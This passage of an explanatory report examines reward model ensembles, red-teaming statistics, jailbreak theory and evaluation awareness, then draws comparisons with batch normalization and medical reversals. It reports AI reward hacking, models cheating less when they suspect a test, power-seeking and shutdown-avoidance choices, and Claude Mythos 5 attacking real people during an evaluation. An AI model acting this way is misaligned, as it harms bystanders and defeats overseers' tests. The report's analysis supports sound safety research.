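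Giving the evaluator a little outside information worked better. When Rentschler and Roberts returned to self-evaluation but included the correct answer in 1% of the evaluator's prompts, accuracy declined only slightly. When 10% of the prompts included the answer, accuracy stayed stable.

Where no answer key exists, developers can try to correct the mistakes they find in a reward model. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a reward model retrained on examples of the behaviours a policy had exploited. The retrained model was about as accurate as the original on ordinary test data, but a new policy still hacked it, mostly in new ways.

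### How much averaging can remove

Simple arithmetic explains why adding members stops helping. Treat each reward model's error on a response as the sum of a part that all members share and a part of its own. Let s² be the variance of each member's error, and c the correlation between any two members' errors. The shared part then has variance c × s², and each member's own part has variance (1 − c) × s². Averaging n members leaves the shared part unchanged and divides the variance of the rest by n, so the average has error variance

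s² × ( c + (1 − c)/n ).

At c = 0.5, an ensemble of five members has 60% of the original variance, and an infinitely large one has 50%. The typical error is the square root of the variance, so five members reduce the typical error by only about 23%.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) also calculates how much members disagree. If prompts don't shift some members' scores relative to others', the expected variance between their scores is s² × (1 − c) × (n − 1)/n. This and the error variance of the average add up to s², so any part of a member's error that doesn't show up as disagreement remains in the average. The table gives both variances for five members, as percentages of s².

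| Correlation c | Error left in the average | Disagreement between members | Error left with infinitely many members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 80% | 0% |
| 0.39 | 51% | 49% | 39% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 92% | 8% | 90% |

At c = 0.9, the members almost agree, but their average is nearly as unreliable as any one of them. The low disagreement is therefore a warning sign, though a developer might take it as reassurance.

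The correlation of 0.39 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), which measured the errors of nine language models used as judges. At that correlation, nine judges reduce error variance only as much as 2.18 independent ones would. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 test items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The test items were fixed, and no policy was being optimized against the judges. In a smaller experiment by Afrin and Shihab, four open reward models and judges were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones.

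Afrin and Shihab also prove that nobody can detect the shared part of the error from the members' scores alone. If five members all score a response 3, its true value may be 3, or it may be 1 and all five scores are too high by 2. Telling these cases apart takes outside evidence, such as a known correct answer or a careful human check.

With an ensemble, developers can optimize further before errors of a given size appear, but the errors still grow if they keep going. If errors are light-tailed, as normally distributed errors are, picking the highest-scoring of K responses overrates the winner by at most about √(2 × v × ln K) on average, where v is the error variance of the score. If an ensemble cuts v to 60% of a single reward model's, ln K can grow by two thirds before the bound returns to the single model's. A search through about 2,150 responses with the ensemble then has the same bound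 as a search through 100 with the single model.

### Converging on the members' average

In 2026 Monteiro Paes and colleagues proved that as an ensemble grows, the true reward of a policy trained on it approaches that of a policy trained on the average score each response would get over infinitely many runs of the reward models' training process. They assume that the reward models come from independent runs of that process, that all rewards are bounded, and that the policy maximises the ensemble's average score minus a penalty. Their bound on the difference in true reward is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of reward models, so quadrupling n halves the bound.

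As the ensemble grows, the policy approaches the best possible one for that β if the process's average equals the true reward. If the average is biased, the policy instead approaches the one that the biased reward favours. Independent runs can share a bias because they may use the same labels and pretrained model. Monteiro Paes and colleagues, who ran no experiments with ensembles, offer this as an explanation of the hacks that Eisenstein and colleagues found.

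Both outcomes can occur in the earlier example, where the reference policy gives a flawed answer 0.1% of the time and a good answer 10% of the time. The flawed answer's true reward is 0, but a faulty reward model scores it 2. The good answer scores 1. Suppose β = 0.1 and some of the five ensemble members have the fault.

| Members with the fault | Average score of the flawed answer | How often the best penalised policy gives it |
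|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.002% |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.1% |
| 3 | 1.2 | 7% |
| 4 | 1.6 | 80% |
| 5 | 2.0 | 99.5% |

Averaging works well when only one or two members have a fault. But if four out of five training runs produce the fault, the policy will still give the flawed answer about 80% of the time, even with a thousand members. Using the lowest score instead would protect the policy as long as at least one member was sound. But it would also penalise any good answer that one member underrated, and Eisenstein and colleagues found it generally worse than averaging. Neither rule helps when all the members have the fault.

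### Do frontier developers use them?

Published training recipes show little sign of reward model ensembles. InstructGPT used a single reward model. Meta trained two for Llama 2, but one scored helpfulness and the other safety, so a difference between their scores did not measure uncertainty about either. Monteiro Paes and colleagues call ensembling widely used, but they cite research papers rather than developers' accounts of how they trained their products. Leading companies disclose too little about their current reward models to rule out that they use ensembles.

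The extra compute is one reason to avoid ensembles, since every member has to score every response during training. Some researchers therefore merge several reward models into one by averaging their weights, and Google reported using weight-averaged reward models for Gemma 3, an open model from 2025. The merged model takes the same compute to run as a single one, but it gives only one score, so developers can no longer see where the reward models disagree.

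*UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026) compared a merged reward model with ensembles of four. To make the merged model, they trained a network with several internal "experts" and then merged the experts into one ordinary network. On a language model with 1.1 billion parameters, the versions that activated more experts at a time during training generally reached higher gold scores than the ensembles, however the ensembles combined their scores. The gold scores still declined after peaking, so merging did not eliminate reward hacking either.

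### The verdict on reward model ensembles

The assumption that an ensemble keeps a policy away from a reward model's errors is only partly correct. It holds for errors that differ between members, and pretraining the members separately makes more of their errors differ. It fails for errors that come from the labels or from tendencies the members share, and reinforcement learning tends to find those once exploiting the other errors no longer increases the reward. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, likewise describes ensembles as more robust than single reward models but unable to eliminate hacking.

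Agreement among reward models does not show that a high score is deserved, so it fails as a safety check. High disagreement is still a good reason to ask a person.

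## What can red-teaming establish about a model's safety?

If every reward model in an ensemble shares a mistake, someone outside the training process has to notice the resulting behaviour. Red-teaming is the most organised way to look for such behaviour. Developers use it to find faults they can repair, but they also present it as evidence that a model is safe to release, which requires much stronger assumptions.

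### From war games to chatbots

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the name to a war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for its own forces and red pieces for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which a red team played the Soviet Union. The National Security Agency brought the idea to computer security in the 1980s, when independent evaluators acted as attackers to find weaknesses in classified systems. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Pentagon set up formal red teams to challenge its analysts' shared assumptions.

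Language model developers took up the practice in 2022. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Ethan Perez and colleagues at DeepMind used one language model to write questions for a chatbot with 280 billion parameters, and a classifier to flag offensive replies. Half a million questions produced 18,444 offensive replies, or about 3.7%. The team then used reinforcement learning to train the question-writing model to provoke such replies. With a weak KL penalty, the rate rose above 40%, but the model was mostly exploiting one fault, since more than three quarters of its questions contained the same word.

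Later that year Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic published *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*. They paid 324 people to attack models of three sizes, the largest with 52 billion parameters, and released a dataset of 38,961 attacks. Among models trained with RLHF, larger ones were harder to attack, while plain language models showed no such trend. Models whose replies were chosen from 16 samples for low harmfulness scores were the hardest to attack, though often because they were evasive. About 50 workers made roughly 80% of the attacks. Workers had limited time, and *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) reports that some kept returning to one kind of harm because it was easy to provoke.

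### Red-teaming in official policy

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI mentioned red-teaming eight times and defined it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". It required developers of the largest models to report their red-team results to the federal government. It also told agencies to write guidelines for using red-teaming for "assessing and managing the safety, security, and trustworthiness" of models. Doing that takes more than finding flaws, and the order did not explain how red-teaming would accomplish it. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

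The European Union's AI Act has a similar requirement that is still in force. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" have had to conduct and document adversarial testing to identify and reduce such risks. The law presumes a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

American measures from 2026 concentrate on published plans, incident reports and audits. California's SB 53, in force since January, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act will do the same from January 2027, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Reuters reported in December 2026, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external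 auditor*, that six companies had voluntarily agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Those auditors will probably see red-team results, and will have to decide how strongly a test that finds no problems supports the claim that a model is safe.

### One name for many kinds of test

Feffer and colleagues compared six red-teaming exercises: tests of Bing Chat, GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher and two versions of Claude, and a public event at the hacker conference DEF CON. Some organisations ran a single round, and others used early results to choose what to examine next. One exercise looked for risks to national security, while others looked for "harmful" behaviour in general. The testers were hand-picked experts, paid crowdworkers, conference visitors or other language models. Experts usually had more time, and sometimes had access to versions of a model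 without safeguards.

These choices affected what the testers found. Crowdworkers with a time limit mostly found harms that were quick to produce, so risks that take longer to explore may have gone untested. Organisations published examples of harmful behaviour in only half of the six cases, and no standard specifies what they should disclose. Feffer and colleagues cite a survey in which 98% of respondents from leading AI laboratories agreed that laboratories should commission outside red teams before deploying powerful models. Despite this support, there is very little agreement about what red-teaming consists of. Feffer and colleagues consider it useful, but think that offering it as an answer to every safety concern "verges on security theater".

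Microsoft has one of the longest records of red-teaming AI products. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company's red team had completed more than 80 operations covering more than 100 products by October 2024. The team starts from the harm a product could do, which depends on where people use it. A language model that summarises patient records can do much more damage than the same model helping with creative writing. Bullwinkel and colleagues also distinguish red-teaming from benchmarking, because a benchmark measures harms that somebody has already defined, while a red team can look for new ones, such as those that come with a model's growing ability to persuade. One of their eight lessons is that the work of securing AI systems will never be complete.

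Majumdar and colleagues object that AI companies bring in red teams too late. A military red team could question a plan before anyone carried it out, but AI red teams mostly test a model that already exists. By then nobody is likely to ask whether the problem needed AI, or how the product might fail even if the model works. They propose red-teaming at seven stages, from the first idea to the system's retirement. Even a well-run test of a finished model can't cover everything they want examined. If a hospital relies on a chatbot for decisions it should leave to doctors, the fault lies in the hospital's plan, and testers who see only the chatbot will miss it.

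### Finding faults and showing safety

People claim that red-teaming finds faults developers can fix. They also make a different claim, that finding no faults shows the model is safe.

Red-teaming can easily show that a model has faults. One harmful reply proves that the model can give it, however unusual the prompt and however the tester found it. The 2022 experiments produced thousands of such replies. It is harder to establish whether the repairs last, but there are signs of progress. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) describes how long the institute's red-teamers needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules. That time rose about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours, but every system they tested remained vulnerable.

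Repairs can also replace one fault with another. When researchers retrained a reward model on the behaviours that one policy had exploited, the next policy mostly exploited different ones. Developers therefore have to test again after each repair, and earlier trials that found no faults are weaker evidence of safety because they were run on a slightly different model.

### The rule of three

The claim about clean results needs some arithmetic. Suppose testers run n independent trials and see no failures. If the model fails at a rate p, the probability of a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that still leaves a 5% chance of a clean run is the solution of

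(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

If a model goes through 10,000 red-team trials without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the limit is about three divided by the number of trials. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the trials can't show that. If people use the model 100 million times a day, a rate of 3 in 10,000 means 30,000 failures a day. To bring the limit down to one failure a day, testers would need 300 million trials without a failure.

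The weaker limit is good enough for some failures. A developer may tolerate 30,000 clumsy answers a day, but not that many answers that help someone build a weapon.

The calculation also assumes that testers recognise every failure. If a classifier catches only 60% of failures, the limit after 10,000 clean trials rises from 3 to 5 in 10,000. If it never flags a particular kind of failure, no number of trials lowers the limit for that kind. Feffer and colleagues point out that the classifiers used in automated red-teaming are trained on existing datasets, which contain only certain types of offensive reply.

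The independence of the trials matters just as much. Suppose 10,000 prompts are variations on 100 themes, and the prompts within each theme always succeed or fail together. The testers have then run only 100 independent trials, so the limit is about 3%. A few dozen people wrote most of the attacks in Ganguli's dataset, and Perez's questions were repetitive, which suggests that large red-teaming exercises contain fewer independent trials than their totals imply.

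### The same limit in 1993

Reliability engineers reached this limit with aircraft control software decades before anyone red-teamed a chatbot. A common target was less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight, or about 114,000 years.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), asked what a period without failures should lead us to expect. Someone who starts with no strong opinion about the failure rate, and then sees t hours without a failure, should give the next s hours a chance of about

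t / (t + s)

of also passing without one. If s equals t, the chance is one half. A thousand clean hours therefore give even odds on another thousand. The formula works for trials as well as hours. After 10,000 clean trials, the chance that the next 100 million uses will all be clean is about 1 in 10,000.

Someone who already has good reasons to trust the software can reach a more favourable figure, but Littlewood and Strigini showed that the confidence then comes almost entirely from those reasons. A thousand hours of testing can make someone sure of a billion hours of reliable operation only if they were nearly sure before the test began.

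Ricky Butler and George Finelli, of NASA, came to the same conclusion that year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Testing many copies at once doesn't help enough. By the rule of three, showing that a program fails at most once in a billion hours requires three billion hours without a failure, which would take 10,000 copies 34 years of running day and night. They also considered whether several separately written programs could check each other. The programs' failure rates can be multiplied to get a much lower combined rate only if the programs fail independently, and experiments had found that they tend to fail on the same inputs. Confirming independence at the required level would take as much testing as measuring the reliability directly. Reward models in an ensemble also tend to fail on the same inputs.

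The comparison with aircraft is too pessimistic for short chatbot conversations. Testing flight software realistically takes an hour for each hour of flight, whereas a developer can send a chatbot millions of short prompts in parallel, so 300 million trials would be expensive but not impossible. An agent that works on a single task for a day is more like the aircraft, and few developers could afford 300 million days of testing. Even for chatbots, somebody has to judge the outputs, and the trials have to resemble conditions after release.

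### Behaviour that training makes rarer

The 1993 results apply to any system and use no information about how it works. In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023), Wolf, Avnery and colleagues used the fact that a language model's output depends on the text it is given. They proved that, under certain assumptions, if a model has any chance of behaving badly, some prompt makes it do so almost every time.

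Their proof treats the model's probability distribution as a mixture of two components, one well behaved and one badly behaved. Call the weight of the bad component w. A prompt changes the weights in the same way that evidence changes beliefs under Bayes' rule. Suppose each sentence of some prompt is more probable under the bad component, by an average of δ nats. After n such sentences, the odds of the bad component against the good one are about

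w / (1 − w) × exp(δ × n).

If a model's bad component has a weight of one in a million and δ is 1, a 14-sentence prompt raises that weight to about 55%, and a 20-sentence prompt raises it to 99.8%. If further training makes the bad component a thousand times rarer, the prompt needs only about seven more sentences, because the required length grows with the logarithm of the rarity.

This matters for RLHF because the best penalised policy can make a response rarer but never remove it. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, it can make a response at most about 22,000 times rarer, and ten more sentences in the prompt would cancel that reduction.

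A language model normally gives every possible text some probability, so it is easy to accept that bad behaviour has a nonzero chance. The more questionable assumption is that the two components stay distinguishable. Each additional sentence must supply at least δ nats of evidence on average, however long the prompt already is. If a model learned to stop treating a prompt as evidence about how it should behave, δ could fall towards zero and the argument would fail. Wolf and colleagues measured plausible values of δ on Meta's LLaMA models and used the theory to produce misbehaviour in practice. They also found preliminary signs that RLHF makes bad behaviour more distinguishable, which would shorten the prompts needed to produce it.

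With further assumptions, the result extends to models that begin each conversation with instructions to behave well, and to conversations made up of short messages. Choosing the best of several responses doesn't give a guarantee either. But the proofs concern only the model itself, and a company can also limit prompt length or place a separate filter in front of the model. A real model can also read only a limited amount of text.

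The theorem means that if training has made a harmful behaviour rare without removing it, red-teaming that finds no harmful prompt can't establish that none exists. It gives no information about how often users will come across such a prompt or how hard an attacker would have to look for one.

### Forecasting failures nobody has seen

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, tried to estimate how often rare failures occur. They measured each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's response to that query shows the unwanted behaviour. An ordinary test records only whether the model failed, but a query can fail to produce a harmful answer in a hundred attempts and still have a small chance of producing one on the next. For a specific harmful text, the researchers can calculate this chance from the probabilities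 the model gives to each token, without waiting for the text to appear.

The researchers then examine how the highest elicitation probability grows with the number of queries. Q(n) is the elicitation probability that one query in n exceeds. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare extremes such as record floods, suggests that −ln Q(n) often falls by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. The researchers fit this pattern to the ten riskiest test queries and extrapolate to larger n.

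Suppose the worst query in a hundred has a one-in-a-million chance of eliciting the unwanted behavior, and the worst in a thousand has a one-in-10,000 chance. The base-10 logarithm of the probability has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4, so the forecast is that it will shrink by another third each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the worst one | Basis |
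|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% | Forecast |

A team that asked each of the thousand test queries once would almost certainly have reported a clean result.

To test their forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from small subsets of the queries and compared them with results from the rest. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk of misuse across 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. Across all their settings, including those with only 100 queries, forecasts of the worst query's elicitation probability were that close 72% of the time.

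The remaining forecasts could be very wrong, with an average error across those settings of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the queries instead of just the riskiest ten, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. Underestimates are more dangerous because they give developers a false sense of security.

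The method also worked on a different kind of failure. The researchers wrote 100,000 sets of instructions that gave a model various jobs and personalities, then used multiple-choice questions to test whether it would choose to seek power or avoid shutdown. Forecasts of how many sets of instructions would lead to such choices were off by about one order of magnitude on average, compared with four orders of magnitude for the simpler method. The model's answers to these questions may differ from how it would act.

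This method improves on the rule of three because it extracts information from trials in which nothing went wrong. But its longest forecasts covered deployments up to about a thousand times larger than the test, and going from 1,000 test queries to 100 million daily uses is a 100,000-fold increase. Jones and colleagues expect the pattern to extend that far, but checking this would require the very large test that the method is supposed to replace. They also assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, and that attackers don't adapt to the model.

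### Testers, users and attackers

Red-teamers rarely draw their prompts from real use, and usually don't intend to. In *Reality Check*, Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) assign red-teaming to identifying failures and field testing to finding out how common those failures are in regular use. The rule of three puts an upper limit on how common failures are, so applying it to red-team results confuses the two tasks.

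Red-team prompts are deliberately harder than ordinary ones, so a clean result is more reassuring than one from ordinary use, but only for failures that the testers thought of. If 1% of their prompts touch on a dangerous subject and only 0.01% of users' prompts do, 10,000 red-team trials test that subject as thoroughly as a million ordinary conversations. Red-teaming provides no evidence about subjects that no tester raised, regardless of the number of trials.

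The statistics are harder to apply to attackers, because attackers learn. Suppose ten testers search for 40 hours each and find no way around a model's safeguards. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, another 400 hours of similar searching would have an even chance of finding nothing. If a thousand outsiders each spend an hour trying, the chance that all of them fail drops to 400/1,400, or about 29%. Even that estimate would be too high if the outsiders were more skilled than the testers or shared ideas.

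Attackers share what works, so failures after release aren't independent. A harmful prompt that one user in 100 million would have written can reach a million people the next day. The failure rate measured before release is then a poor predictor of the rate afterwards. Measuring how long skilled testers need to break a system, as the UK institute did, avoids some of this difficulty because it estimates how much effort an attack takes, but it can't rule out that someone will find a quicker way.

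Differences between tests and real use can also make a model look worse than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how agents working on long tasks responded to warnings, restrictions or obstacles in OpenAI's safety evaluations and in similar situations in actual use. All six models did worse in the evaluations. So we can't just subtract a safety margin from test results on the assumption that tests make a model look safer than it is.

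### Models that suspect a test

A language model can recognise that it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) examined this before the release of Claude Mythos 5.2. In one test, the model considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

The model may suspect a test without changing its behavior. It may also have the same suspicion during ordinary work, in which case the test would still be representative. But if it behaves well whenever it suspects a test, only the 4% of trials without that suspicion are informative, which leaves 400 of the 10,000 clean trials. The upper limit on its failure rate when it doesn't suspect a test then rises to 0.75%, or 750,000 failures in 100 million uses.

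Other figures for test awareness are lower, but they count different things. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites Anthropic's finding that an earlier model privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used a stricter measure, which counts transcripts where readings of the model's internal activity connect its awareness to a choice it made. This figure was 43%, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives almost no estimate of how the awareness changes behaviour, or in which direction. Readers would need that information to adjust the safety results.

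Small experiments have begun to measure how models' behaviour changes when they are told they are being tested. For *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the LessWrong author peralice gave models a task they could complete by cheating. Adding one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same line made little difference to its predecessor, Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%. The result comes from a single task and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative.

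Hsu and Arnesen found that merely telling an agent it was in an evaluation made no significant difference to its performance, but telling it what the evaluation was testing made a large difference. Performance moved in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct or wrong. The two findings may be compatible, since peralice's line mentioned behaviour, which hinted at the purpose. If so, counting how often a model suspects a test is a poor way to judge the test's value, and developers would need to know what the model thinks the testers want.

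When a model suspects it is being tested, its good behaviour loses much more value as evidence than its bad behaviour does. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity evaluations, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. Good behaviour from a model that suspects a test is weaker evidence, because the suspicion may be the reason for it.

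### The verdict on red-teaming

Red-teaming finds faults that developers can fix. This claim is confirmed for experts, crowdworkers and automated searches, and it needs no assumption about sampling. Developers still have to check each repair with new tests, since the repaired model may fail in a different way.

A clean red-teaming result limits how common failures can be, provided that the trials resemble real use, the graders recognise failures, and the model behaves the same way when it isn't being tested. It doesn't show that a model is safe from rare and serious failures, which matter most in deciding whether to release a powerful model. Reliability engineers had shown why in 1993. By then, some safety-critical industries were combining tests with other evidence in structured arguments called safety cases.

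## How have methods in other fields fared once they were tested or explained?

Researchers in other fields have also adopted methods before learning why they work, or whether they do. The closest comparison comes from machine learning itself, where engineers kept using a popular method after experiments contradicted the accepted explanation for it.

### Batch normalization

Batch normalization rescales the signals inside a neural network while it trains. Ioffe and Szegedy introduced it at Google in *Batch Normalization* (2015). The network trains on small batches of examples. For each unit, the method takes the unit's values across a batch, subtracts their average and divides by their standard deviation. If a unit outputs 2, 4, 6 and 8 for a batch of four images, the method changes these values to −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The network then multiplies the results by one learned number and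 adds another, so training can restore the original scale where that helps.

With this change, an image classifier reached its previous accuracy in one-fourteenth as many training steps. An ensemble of such networks had the right label among its top five guesses for all but 4.9% of the images in a standard test, a lower error rate than that of human raters.

Ioffe and Szegedy thought batch normalization worked by reducing "internal covariate shift". Each layer of a network learns from the outputs of earlier layers, which change whenever those layers update, so it has to keep adapting to new inputs. If the average and spread of its inputs stay fixed, it should learn faster.

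Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt complained in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018) that the paper never specified how to measure this shift. Other researchers had nevertheless repeated the explanation as fact, and one 2015 paper already called the problem "well known".

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018) tested the explanation in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* They trained an image classifier with batch normalization and added random noise after each normalization. The noise's average and spread changed at every training step, which made the layers' inputs less stable than in a network without normalization. The noisy network still trained almost as well as one with ordinary batch normalization, and much better than one without it. The same noise stopped the network without normalization from training.

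They also measured internal covariate shift in a way closer to the original idea, by how much a layer's gradient changes when the earlier layers update. By this measure, networks with batch normalization often had more shift than networks without it.

Santurkar and colleagues proposed instead that batch normalization makes the training problem smoother. A gradient gives the best direction for a very small step. If the gradient changes abruptly nearby, a larger step can make the network worse, so training has to go slowly. Early in training, gradients along the direction of a step changed almost a hundred times less with batch normalization than without it. They also proved that it has a smoothing effect under certain conditions. Other ways of rescaling the signals worked about as well, even when they made the layers' inputs less stable, and Santurkar and colleagues called batch normalization's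 success "somewhat serendipitous".

As an alternative to smoothing, *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) credits the way the method separates the length of a unit's weights from their direction, so that training can adjust each one on its own. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) prefers the smoothing explanation because it is easier to test, but *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) still teaches the old one, that batch normalization solves the problem of internal covariate shift.

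None of this has harmed the method's reputation. In July 2025, Ioffe and Szegedy received the International Conference on Machine Learning's Test of Time Award. IEEE's *Batch normalization* describes the method as still standard in convolutional networks, which mostly process images. According to *On the Mathematical Relationship Between Layer Normalization and Dynamic Activation Functions* (2025), transformers, the networks behind language models, mostly use related methods that don't depend on the other examples in a batch.

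Transformers may not need normalization layers. *Transformers without Normalization* (2025) replaced them with a simple function that squashes extreme values without calculating an average. *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (2025) then found a similar function that outperformed normalization on images, speech and DNA sequences.

Engineers didn't need a correct explanation because they wanted faster training and could measure it in every run. Dropout likewise remained in use as a remedy for overfitting. Its disputed explanation mattered only once people relied on it to justify using dropout for a new purpose, measuring uncertainty.

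### The alchemy dispute

Batch normalization was one of the examples in a public argument about methods that nobody understands. In December 2017 Ali Rahimi, then at Google, accepted an award at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, for a paper he and Ben Recht had written ten years earlier. In his speech he said that "machine learning has become alchemy" (Synced, 2017).

Rahimi accepted that alchemy produces useful results. He objected that researchers can accumulate tricks that work without learning which parts of them matter, and that this becomes dangerous as the stakes rise. In a passage quoted in Live Science's *Google AI Expert*, he noted that alchemists also believed they could turn base metals into gold. He thought alchemy was fine for photo-sharing services but not for the more important systems people were starting to build with machine learning.

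Besides batch normalization, he pointed to the fragility of training. Changing the order in which a computer added numbers had led to a very different trained network in one case, and a small change in rounding had ruined a training run in another. Rahimi and Recht qualified the rounding example in *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), after a colleague traced the failure to a software bug. The new rounding had turned a setting of 0.999 into 1, which made the program divide by zero.

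Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, called the comparison insulting and wrong. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he argued that inventions have almost always come before the theory that explains them. His examples were the telescope and optics, the steam engine and thermodynamics, the airplane and aerodynamics, radio and information theory, and the computer and computer science. He thought this order was natural because theorists prefer simple problems and take up complicated ones only once they have become important in practice.

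LeCun also argued that demanding theory first does harm. He said the field abandoned neural networks for more than ten years, despite ample evidence that they worked, because training was not guaranteed to converge on a good solution. Researchers used methods with proofs instead, which he compared to looking for lost keys under a street light because the light is better there.

Rahimi and LeCun disagreed less than their exchange suggests. In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi agreed that alchemical approaches were important and wrote that "math for math's sake won't help". He was asking for simple experiments and simple theorems. The addendum likewise defines rigor mainly as better experiments and contains a call for "more effort in justification, not less invention". LeCun's historical examples are a good reply to a demand for theory before use, but Rahimi had not made that demand. The work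 by Santurkar and colleagues a few months later was close to what he had asked for, and they thanked him and Recht for comments on a draft.

LeCun's list is also a list of successes. A 2021 Quanta Magazine column supporting his view correctly describes how thermodynamics grew out of decades of tinkering with steam engines. But such accounts rarely include devices that failed before anyone understood them, so we can't use the list to estimate how often methods without a theory turn out well.

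Thomas Krendl Gilbert, quoted by VentureBeat, objected to the comparison for another reason. He argued that earlier engineers relied on a natural science that already explained the basic mechanisms, so they knew what building a larger dam would take. In his view, nobody has such a science for large language models.

### When doctors test what they already do

Medicine has a count of failures alongside successes, which the alchemy dispute lacked. For *A decade of reversal* (2013), Vinay Prasad and colleagues reviewed the original articles published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* from 2001 to 2010. Of 2,044 articles, 1,344 concerned a medical practice. Most of those examined something new, and only 363 tested an established practice. The researchers counted a practice as reversed if it did no better than a lesser treatment, and as reaffirmed if it did better.

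| Result for the established practice | Articles | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed | 146 | 40.2% |
| Reaffirmed | 138 | 38.0% |
| Inconclusive | 79 | 21.8% |

Advisory Board (2013), a health care research company, reported this as "About 40% of current medical practices may be ineffective". The study can't support that conclusion, because researchers are more likely to test practices they doubt.

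Suppose doctors use 1,000 practices, of which 100 don't work. If researchers test half of the useless practices but only one in twelve of the useful ones, they will report 50 reversals and 75 reaffirmations. Reversals make up 40% of the tested practices, although only 10% of all the practices are useless. Editors may add to the distortion if they prefer surprising results. There is also a bias in the other direction. Doctors may think it unethical to withhold a treatment they firmly believe in, so it can go untested for a long time even if it is useless.

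The share of medical practices that later research contradicts varies widely with how the practices are selected. *Towards understanding the de-adoption of low-value clinical practices* compared seven searches of the medical literature, in which the share ranged from 16% to 46%. The lowest figure came from 45 highly cited studies that had claimed a treatment worked. Later research contradicted seven of them and found weaker effects in another seven.

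*A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) was a larger search, covering three leading journals and 3,017 randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets which treatment. It found 396 reversals, or 13% of all the trials, but 1,373 of the trials tested new practices. Among the trials of established practices, the share was about 24%, well below the 40% in the earlier study. Systematic reviews, which pool the evidence from many studies, confirmed only 53% of the reversals. For the rest, the reviews were inconclusive or didn't exist.

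So nobody knows what share of medical practice is useless, but the studies show that hundreds of treatments entered guidelines or regular use and then failed a fair test. Many had a plausible explanation. For example, doctors treated cancer that had spread to the liver by infusing drugs directly into the liver's artery, which should deliver a higher dose to the tumour with fewer side effects. Tumours responded more often, but patients lived a median of 14.7 months, compared with 14.8 months for those who received the drugs through a vein.

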